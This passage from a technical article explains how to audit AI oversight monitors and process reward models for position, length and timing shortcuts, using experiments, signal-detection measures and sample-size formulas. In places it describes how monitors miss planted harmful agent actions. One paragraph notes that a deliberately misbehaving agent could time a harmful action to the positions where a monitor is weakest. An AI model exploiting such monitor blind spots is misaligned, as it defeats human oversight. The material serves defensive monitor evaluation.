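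Agrawal and colleagues built about 26,000 pairs from the human labels in PRM800K. Adding displaced steps (later steps offered too early and labeled wrong) raised the total to about 220,000 pairs. Training starts with easy pairs, where the PRM already scores the correct step much higher, and moves to harder ones. It excludes pairs where the PRM scores the incorrect step higher. The paper lists 12,000 pairs used without the displaced steps and 132,000 with them.

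The table gives the results on PRMBench for Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

| Training | Wrong steps passed as correct | Correct steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original PRM | 69.3% | 95.4% |
| Paired steps only | 61.1% | 92.4% |
| Displaced steps, one label at a time | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 87.3% |

PRISM passes far fewer wrong steps than either part of the method alone. Its hit rate rises from 30.7% to 52.9%, but its false-alarm rate also rises, from 4.6% to 12.7%.

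Much of this change could come from a stricter standard. If the scores of right and wrong steps were normally distributed with equal spread, the original PRM would catch about 51% of wrong steps at a cut-off matching PRISM's false-alarm rate. Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off for PRISM across a range of cut-offs, so real scores may not fit that assumption. On ProcessBench, however, PRISM's combined score for faulty and clean solutions stayed within a point of the original PRM's on the two easier problem sets and fell by 1 to 2 points on the two harder ones.

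PRISM was designed to counter the shortage of wrong steps in PRM data, and the paper doesn't report results by position. PRISM's gains therefore can't show that the original PRM had a position shortcut.

### Do displaced steps create a new cue?

Nearly 90% of the 220,000 pairs use a displaced step as the wrong option, and that step always comes from later in the solution. A model could do well on these pairs by rejecting whichever step sounds closer to a conclusion, perhaps because it states a final answer or uses a symbol that the solution hasn't introduced yet.

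This is often good reasoning, as with the quadratic root offered too early. But a model that relied on how advanced a step sounds might also reject a valid step that skips some routine algebra, and PRISM's extra false alarms could include such cases.

The benchmark is a partial check. PRISM's score on circular reasoning, an error in the order of an argument, rose from 55.0 to 66.0, its largest gain on any kind of error. Training on the ordinary pairs alone raised it to 63.2, so the displaced steps seem to have contributed little of that gain. A more direct test would be to give the PRM correct solutions with and without their routine steps and compare the false alarms.

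Displaced steps would cause more trouble in agent runs, where the order of actions is often flexible. In the kettle run, the agent could sensibly read the returns policy right after finding the customer's account. PRISM's method would take that policy lookup from step 3, present it as step 2 and label it as wrong. A developer adapting the method to agents would first have to check that each displaced action depends on something the agent hasn't done yet.

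### Practice on long transcripts

Martin and Roger also tried to train a better monitor by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on two kinds of data. They used inputs of 65,000 tokens, whereas their padding experiments covered up to 800,000.

One dataset consisted of real coding transcripts with a one-line synthetic attack inserted. Training on it greatly improved detection on the test with short, obvious attacks, which was built in nearly the same way as the training data. The training made no statistically significant difference on MonitorBench transcripts with harmless activity added at the start.

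The other dataset contained computer-generated records, such as a log of company spending with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on it helped slightly with the obvious attacks but made the monitor worse on the padded MonitorBench transcripts. Attempts to make the logs more varied didn't help.

The large gain shows that GPT-4.1 could do much better on long transcripts than it did without training. But Martin and Roger suspect that the model mainly became more alert to out-of-place commands, which would help little with subtler actions. The experiment also didn't compare training sets with different attack positions, so it doesn't test for a position shortcut. The result suggests that researchers who retrain a monitor on balanced data should test it on transcripts made in a different way from the training data.

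Training a monitor on more kinds of task may help it generalize. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), the same two researchers trained models on several classification tasks, each with its own prompt. The models improved on unseen tasks in related domains but sometimes failed to follow a completely different prompt.

### When balancing makes a monitor worse

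Balancing can hurt a monitor's performance if errors really are more common at some positions in the runs it will check. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect with retrievers on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark whose evidence is mostly near the start of documents. Retrievers trained on early passages averaged 0.491, against 0.357 for those trained on balanced data. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the retrievers trained on balanced data did better, averaging 0.393 against 0.351.

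Agent errors can depend on position too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the runs with a label for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. Annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so the pattern doesn't come from a rule that marks every step after a mistake as wrong. Hard tasks may still explain part of it, because agents make more errors throughout them.

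Even if one error makes the next more likely, errors needn't keep becoming more common as a run goes on. Suppose a step is wrong 4.5% of the time after a correct step and 54% of the time after a wrong one, or 12 times as often. The share of wrong steps then rises from 4.5% at the first step to nearly 9% by the sixth, and stays there. A monitor trained on balanced data can still detect that the previous step was wrong, so it can estimate much of this risk without using the step number.

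Balancing can make a monitor less accurate when position does carry information. Suppose that 80% of bad steps and 20% of good ones contain a certain warning sign. As in the earlier example, the sign is four times as likely in a bad step as in a good one, and the monitor flags a step if its probability of being bad is at least 30%. The table shows how many bad and good steps the monitor would flag among 1,000 early and 1,000 late steps.

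| Monitor | 2% bad early, 20% late | 20% bad early, 2% late |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 160 bad, 160 good | 16 bad, 196 good |
| Trained on balanced data | 176 bad, 356 good | 176 bad, 356 good |
| Balanced, then adjusted to current rates | 160 bad, 160 good | 160 bad, 160 good |

If the rates stay as they were in training, the balanced monitor finds 16 more bad steps than the original but raises 196 more false alarms. If the rates swap, the original monitor misses 204 of the 220 bad steps, while the balanced one misses 44.

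### Putting the base rate back

The last row of the table uses a correction that needs no retraining. Let π be the share of bad steps in the balanced data and π_t the share at position t in deployment. Then

deployment odds = balanced odds × [π_t / (1 − π_t)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the example, π is 11%. For a step with the warning sign, the balanced monitor gives odds of 11/89 × 4 = 44/89, or a probability of 33%, at any position. With the original rates, the correction changes this to 7.5% for early steps and 50% for late ones, the same values Bayes' rule gave before. If the rates change, the operator only has to change π_t.

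The correction works only if the monitor's scores are accurate probabilities and the content is equally strong evidence at every position. PRISM's loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so an operator would first have to use labeled steps to convert PRISM's scores to probabilities.

The operator also needs a good estimate of π_t, which benchmark labels may not provide. In Naagarajan and Streif's service-desk runs, most of the late labels mark give-up points. Restoring the rate estimated from these labels would help a monitor match them, but it would not help the monitor find actions like the $40 refund.

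An agent that misbehaves deliberately can choose when to act. If correcting the balanced scores makes a monitor less likely to flag steps where past errors were rare, the agent can best hide a harmful action there. An operator worried about sabotage may therefore prefer to leave the scores uncorrected and accept the extra false alarms.

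## How to audit a monitor for position and length shortcuts

Before retraining a monitor or correcting its scores, an operator needs to know whether it has a shortcut and which one. The six tests below are ordered from least to most effort. Plotting labels and scoring simple rules require only a benchmark's labels. Predicting the monitor's flags requires its verdicts on ordinary runs, and the other tests require edited transcripts.

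| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plot labels by position and length | The benchmark would reward a shortcut | Whether the monitor uses one |
| 2. Score content-blind rules | How much a shortcut would earn | How the monitor earned its score |
| 3. Predict the monitor's flags from position and length | Verdicts drift along a run | Whether position or content causes the drift |
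| 4. Place one bad step early, in the middle and late | Position changes the verdict | Whether step number or distance from the end matters |
| 5. Pad before and after separately | The separate effects of position and total length | Whether other padding would have the same effect |
| 6. Reword steps at greater length | A step's length changes the verdict | Whether long tool outputs have the same effect |

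### Labels and content-blind rules

The relative position of step t in a run of n steps is (t − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0 for the first step and 1 for the last. The formula is undefined for one-step runs, so the auditor counts those separately.

The auditor then plots the share of steps labeled bad in each band of relative position. This plot can hide a cue tied to the step number. If the error is always at step 2, its relative position is 0.25 in a 5-step run and 0.02 in a 50-step run. The auditor therefore also plots the share by step number and by distance from the end. Run length and step length are plotted separately.

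Failures from different sources also need separate plots. The AFTraj test set contains 108 planted errors and 55 natural ones. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier that reads one turn at a time, and each found 82 of the 163 errors. But the classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%, so the tie depended on the ratio of planted to natural errors in the set. Task type may explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in the set was planted.

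Next, the auditor scores the content-blind rules, uses held-out runs to choose the best one, and computes the monitor's positional lift over that rule. For a monitor that judges whole runs, the equivalent rules rank runs by step count or transcript length.

Xu and Gao also measure residual accuracy, the monitor's accuracy on the runs that the simple predictor gets wrong. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 failures that the word classifier missed, or 57%, so the two were finding largely different errors despite their equal scores. The measure is useless when the simple predictor is almost perfect. On ALFAgent, for example, the rule that names the last step with reasoning missed one run in 311, too few to measure residual accuracy.

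### Predicting the monitor's own flags

The same plots can use the monitor's flags instead of the labels, but only if good and bad steps are plotted separately. Suppose a monitor flags 80% of bad steps and 5% of good ones throughout a run, and that 2% of early steps and 20% of late steps are bad. It flags 6.5% of all early steps and 20% of all late ones only because bad steps are more common late in the run. A plot of good steps alone would show a constant rate of 5%.

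With enough data, the auditor can fit a logistic regression to the good steps and another to the bad ones:

log-odds of a flag = b₀ + b₁ × relative position + b₂ × log step length + b₃ × log run length

A b₁ well above zero among good steps means false alarms become more common later in the run. This model assumes a steady trend and would miss a dip in the middle, so the auditor should also compare flag rates across bands.

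Murugaboopathy and colleagues ran a simpler version on GPT-5-mini's verdicts for PRM800K steps. They scored each verdict 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", subtracted the human label, and correlated the difference with the step's relative position. The correlation was −0.25, so the judge became stricter later in the solution. They pooled good and bad steps, but this probably didn't create the trend, because bad steps in PRM800K tend to come at the end of a record, and any that the judge wrongly accepted would have raised the correlation.

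For monitors that name one step, the auditor can average the signed distance between the named step and the true one. *C2-Faith* (2026) altered one step near the middle of each chain of reasoning and asked three judges to find it. On average, DeepSeek-V3.1 named a step 0.44 steps too early, GPT-4.1 0.82 and o4-mini 1.20. With the altered step near the middle, random guesses would be early about as often as late, so the judges seem to favour early steps. *C2-Faith* suggests that they stop at the first suspicious step. The most biased judge, o4-mini, was also the most accurate at finding the altered step, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the bias.

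These results still come from steps whose content varies with position. The auditor can use them to choose which positions to test, but needs an experiment to establish the cause.

### The same bad step in three places

For each base run, the auditor makes three transcripts of equal length, with the same bad step near the start, in the middle or near the end, and a matching benign version of each. Running the monitor on all six transcripts from every base run gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each position.

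Correcting the bad step makes a better twin than deleting it, because the two stay nearly equal in length. Yang and colleagues corrected the step for two of their four kinds of violation, by reversing a swapped name or category.

Some monitors change their verdict when they read the same transcript twice, so the auditor has to measure this noise too. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested models that choose the better of two answers. They sent every original prompt twice, then sent edited versions whose edits should not have mattered. Their measure of bias, the excess, is

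excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change on a repeat

The model Solar Decide changed about 10% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again. If a monitor like this changed 14% of its verdicts when a step was moved, that would be only about 4 percentage points more than from repetition alone.

Lukassen and colleagues tested whether an excess could be due to chance by shuffling, within each item, which answer counted as the repeat and which as the response to the edit, then recomputing the excess. They did this 10,000 times. Because a large test can make a trivial effect statistically significant, they called a model biased only if the whole 95% interval for its excess lay above 5 points. An auditor can use the same procedure, but should also report hits and false alarms, because the excess doesn't show the direction of the changes.

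### Keeping a moved step valid

When the auditor moves a wrong step, the step has to stay wrong for the same reason. The $40 refund depends on the account, order and policy lookups, so it has to come after all three. For the version with the early error, the auditor can put the lookups at steps 1 to 3, the refund at step 4 and harmless work afterwards.

In the late version, the lookups can stay at the start or move with the refund. If they stay at the start, there is also more text between the refund and the policy that the monitor has to compare it with. The auditor should keep that distance the same at every position, or vary it in a separate test.

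Yang and colleagues identified which tool calls in each original run depended on others and shuffled the calls without breaking those dependencies. People then reviewed a sample of the finished runs.

After each move, a program should renumber the steps, correct references to them (such as "the policy in step 3"), put the timestamps back in order, and update any results the moved action affects. For example, if the agent looks up the order after the refund, the result has to show the payment.

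The auditor then replays the tool calls in their new order on a fresh copy of the database. Each call should return the result shown in the transcript, and only the twin should end in the correct state. The auditor can also use Naagarajan and Streif's replay method for labeling to confirm that the correct outcome first becomes unreachable at the moved step. If replay is impossible, as with live websites, people have to check the runs and discard doubtful ones.

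Asking a language model to approve the edited runs is not enough, since two models approved Xu's biased benchmark before a sign test exposed the bias. A program can compare the bad runs with their error-free twins on length, number of tool calls, dates and amounts. Only the planted error should distinguish them.

### Padding before and after

An auditor can use four versions of the kettle run to separate the effect of position from that of total length. Any padding is harmless work for other customers, placed before step 1 or after step 5 so that the refund stays next to the policy.

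| Steps added before | Steps added after | Refund is at step | Steps in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 60 | 0 | 64 | 65 |
| 30 | 30 | 34 | 65 |
| 0 | 60 | 4 | 65 |

The three padded runs are equally long, so a difference between their verdicts comes from position. If all three get the same verdict and the unpadded run gets a different one, total length is the likely cause. The unpadded run and the one with 60 steps in front both end one step after the refund, so comparing them holds the distance from the end fixed.

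Each version needs a matching counterpart. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger padded the MonitorBench transcripts either in front or on both sides. They did not include a version with padding only at the end, so their results can't fill in this table.

The padding must not change the evidence. When Xu built long sessions around a planted value, a mechanical check found two padding passages that happened to contain values used in the test. In the kettle run, padding that mentions another customer's $40 refund could cause the same problem. Repeating the test with a second kind of padding shows whether the result depends on the padding's content.

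### Rewording at greater length

To test for a step-length shortcut, the auditor has a language model write two paraphrases of the step, one about as long as the original and one longer, and compares the monitor's outputs on the two. Because both versions are paraphrases, the side effects of rewriting largely cancel out.

Another control is to reword a different step. Xu and Gao paraphrased the faulty step in 285 ALFAgent runs and, in a separate version, the step before it. Rewording the faulty step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 1.4 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, while rewording the earlier step lowered each judge's accuracy by less than 2 points. All of these changes were within the range of chance. People who reviewed 60 of the rewrites found 56 equivalent to the original and four slightly different. These results are good evidence that the two judges did not depend on the exact wording,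 but they don't test length because the paraphrases were not meant to be longer.

The auditor should lengthen both the bad step and its benign counterpart. A monitor biased toward passing long steps tends to miss bad steps that are long, and one biased toward flagging them tends to flag long benign steps. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of the 2026 language-model judges they tested marked the better answer down when it was padded. The benchmark they started from pads only the worse answer, so the same bias looks like good judgment there.

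### Clock times and turn counters

Moving a step also changes when it seems to have happened, so a monitor that reacts to time can appear to react to position. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate their own runtime, found time cues in every log it examined, including test durations, file dates, code histories and the agents' own remarks about how long a job should take. Padding copied from another session contains that session's dates, which could reveal where the padding was inserted.

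A separate timing test leaves every step in place and changes only the clock times, or only a counter such as "turn 12 of 50". In the kettle run, the refund could come two minutes or nine hours after the request. The change must not affect what is correct. If the shop accepts returns for 30 days, both times must fall within that period. Changing a turn counter requires similar care, because an agent that is almost out of turns may have good reason to act differently.

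Two studies show how to build such versions, although both test a model's sense of time rather than a monitor. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) made three copies of each conversation, kept the timestamps identical up to the last user message, and varied the gap before that message. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) gave models either consistent or misleading timestamps and asked which of two responses had taken longer to write.

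The closest evidence on judges comes from *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), which labeled one of two answers as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations, so an auditor can't find such a cue by reading a monitor's reasons.

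A 75-year gap is a much cruder cue than a gap of a few hours in a log, and these judges are old models that compared answers. No known study changes only the clock times or turn counters in an agent transcript and measures the effect on a monitor's verdicts.

### Telling a moved threshold from lost sensitivity

The experiments give a hit rate H and a false-alarm rate F at each position. Signal detection theory converts these rates into a sensitivity and a threshold.

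Suppose the monitor's suspicion of good steps follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its suspicion of bad steps has the same spread and a higher mean, d'. The monitor flags every step above a cut-off k. Let z(p) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share p below it, so z(0.5) is 0. Then k = −z(F) and d' − k = z(H), which gives

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

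The threshold c is the distance from the cut-off to the midpoint between the two means. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, a positive c is conservative, which for a monitor means reluctance to flag. Here are two invented monitors:

| Monitor and position | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, early | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| A, late | 90% | 12% | 2.46 | −0.05 |
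| B, early | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| B, middle | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

Monitor A catches more bad items late in the run only because its threshold moved and it flags more of everything. Its sensitivity hardly changed. Monitor B lost sensitivity in the middle of the run, while its cut-off k stayed at 1.64. Its c rose anyway because c is measured from the midpoint between the average scores of good and bad items, and that midpoint moved when bad items scored closer to good ones. An audit should therefore always report the false-alarm rate alongside c.

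Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a real case resembling monitor A. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of how an assistant had verified its choice. The models rejected 39% of correct recommendations when there was no account and 60% when the account was detailed. They caught at least 98% of faulty recommendations at every level of detail. From no account to a detailed one, the threshold c fell from −0.94 to −1.59, while d' rose from 2.42 to 2.66. The detailed accounts were also longer, but length doesn't seem to be the whole cause, since an even longer version didn't produce more false alarms.

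The d' of 2.66 depends partly on the size of the test. With the detailed account, the models caught all of the roughly 285 faulty cases, and z(1) is infinite, so d' cannot be calculated without a correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual one, which is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty cases, and to treat false alarms the same way. If the models had caught all of 2,850 faulty cases, the same formula would have given about 3.3. An auditor whose monitor catches every bad step therefore needs to test it on subtler ones.

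The formulas also assume that suspicion varies equally among bad and good items. If its standard deviation is 1.5 times as large among bad items, d' changes with the cut-off. For example, a monitor might catch 80% of bad items and flag 5% of good ones, which gives a d' of 2.49. Lowering its cut-off until it flags 12% of good items would raise the share of bad items caught to 88% but reduce d' to 2.33. When the monitor returns scores, the auditor can also compute the AUROC at each position, which needs no assumption about the distributions, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes.

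### How many runs an audit needs

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items at each position. Telling a hit rate of 80% from one of 60% takes about 79 bad items per position. Telling a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 12% takes about 245 good ones. By the same formula, a test with 20 bad items per position, the number Yang and colleagues used for each combination of length and position, would detect the drop from 80% to 60% only about 29% of the time.

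Using the same base runs at both positions can reduce the number of runs needed. If moving the step changes 25% of the verdicts from hits to misses and 5% from misses to hits, about 57 base runs are enough.

These sample sizes are large enough to show that a rate changed, but not that sensitivity stayed the same. With 79 bad and 245 good items at each position, monitor A's threshold falls by 0.45, give or take 0.30. Its sensitivity (d') changes by −0.03, give or take 0.59, so the data are still consistent with a sizeable loss of sensitivity. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

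The items also have to be independent, so one refund copied into 79 places counts as a single item. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that accounting for the correlation between steps from the same problem made the standard errors in their regressions 3 to 3.5 times as large. An audit with steps that closely related would need roughly ten times as many steps for the same precision. The simplest safeguard is to draw each item from a different base run and to keep all versions of a base run together when computing confidence intervals.

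### What to report and what to fix

An audit report should state:

- the monitor's version, prompt and cut-off, and how it combines verdicts on steps into a verdict on the run
- the benchmark's labeling rule, with the label plots for each source of failure
- the score of the best content-blind rule, and the monitor's accuracy where that rule fails
- the number of bad and good items tested and flagged at each position and length, with d', c and their intervals
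- the number of base runs, and the share of verdicts that change on a repeat
- how the auditor checked the edited runs, and how many failed the check
- the smallest effect that the auditor decided in advance to treat as important

The remedy depends on the pattern:

| Pattern | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Labels cluster by position, but moving a step doesn't change the verdict | Fix the benchmark and leave the monitor alone |
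| Hits and false alarms rise or fall together, and d' is steady | Recalibrate the scores by position, or retrain on reweighted data |
| d' falls in the middle or in long runs | Use shorter chunks, more frequent checks or a stronger model |
| Verdicts on steps are steady, but the monitor flags more of the long clean runs | Change how it combines steps, and test the cut-off on long clean runs |
| Longer wording changes the verdict | Correct the scores for step length, or train on both wordings |
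| Clock times or counters alone change the verdict | Remove or standardize them where the task doesn't depend on them |

Moving the threshold can't repair lost sensitivity. To catch 80% of bad items in the middle again, monitor B would have to flag 29% of good ones.

A moved threshold may not need repair. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, the best policy is to flag an item when its content is at least β times as likely in a bad item as in a good one, where

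β = (share of good items / share of bad items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Under the normal model, the likelihood ratio at a monitor's cut-off is e^(c × d'). For monitor A, this is 2.7 early in the run and 0.9 late, about a third as high. The shift is right if the odds that a step is bad are about three times as high late in the run and the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays the same. If the odds are the same early and late, or if the agent may choose when to misbehave, the operator should correct the shift.

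For a prompted judge, the correction can be a sentence in the prompt. Murugaboopathy and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how far its acceptance rate was below the human rate, which kinds of step showed the gap, and that it was stricter on later steps. The gap shrank from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9 and false alarms fell by half, but the judge became no better at telling good steps from bad. Telling it only the overall gap worked just as well, so the experiment doesn't show that such feedback stops a judge's strictness from changing with position.

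The same feedback failed with judges that lacked the skill for the task, and it could make well-calibrated ones overcorrect. Murugaboopathy and colleagues therefore keep the new verdicts only if the gap also shrinks on freshly labeled steps. After applying any of these remedies, an auditor should repeat the position and padding tests on base runs not used to choose the fix.
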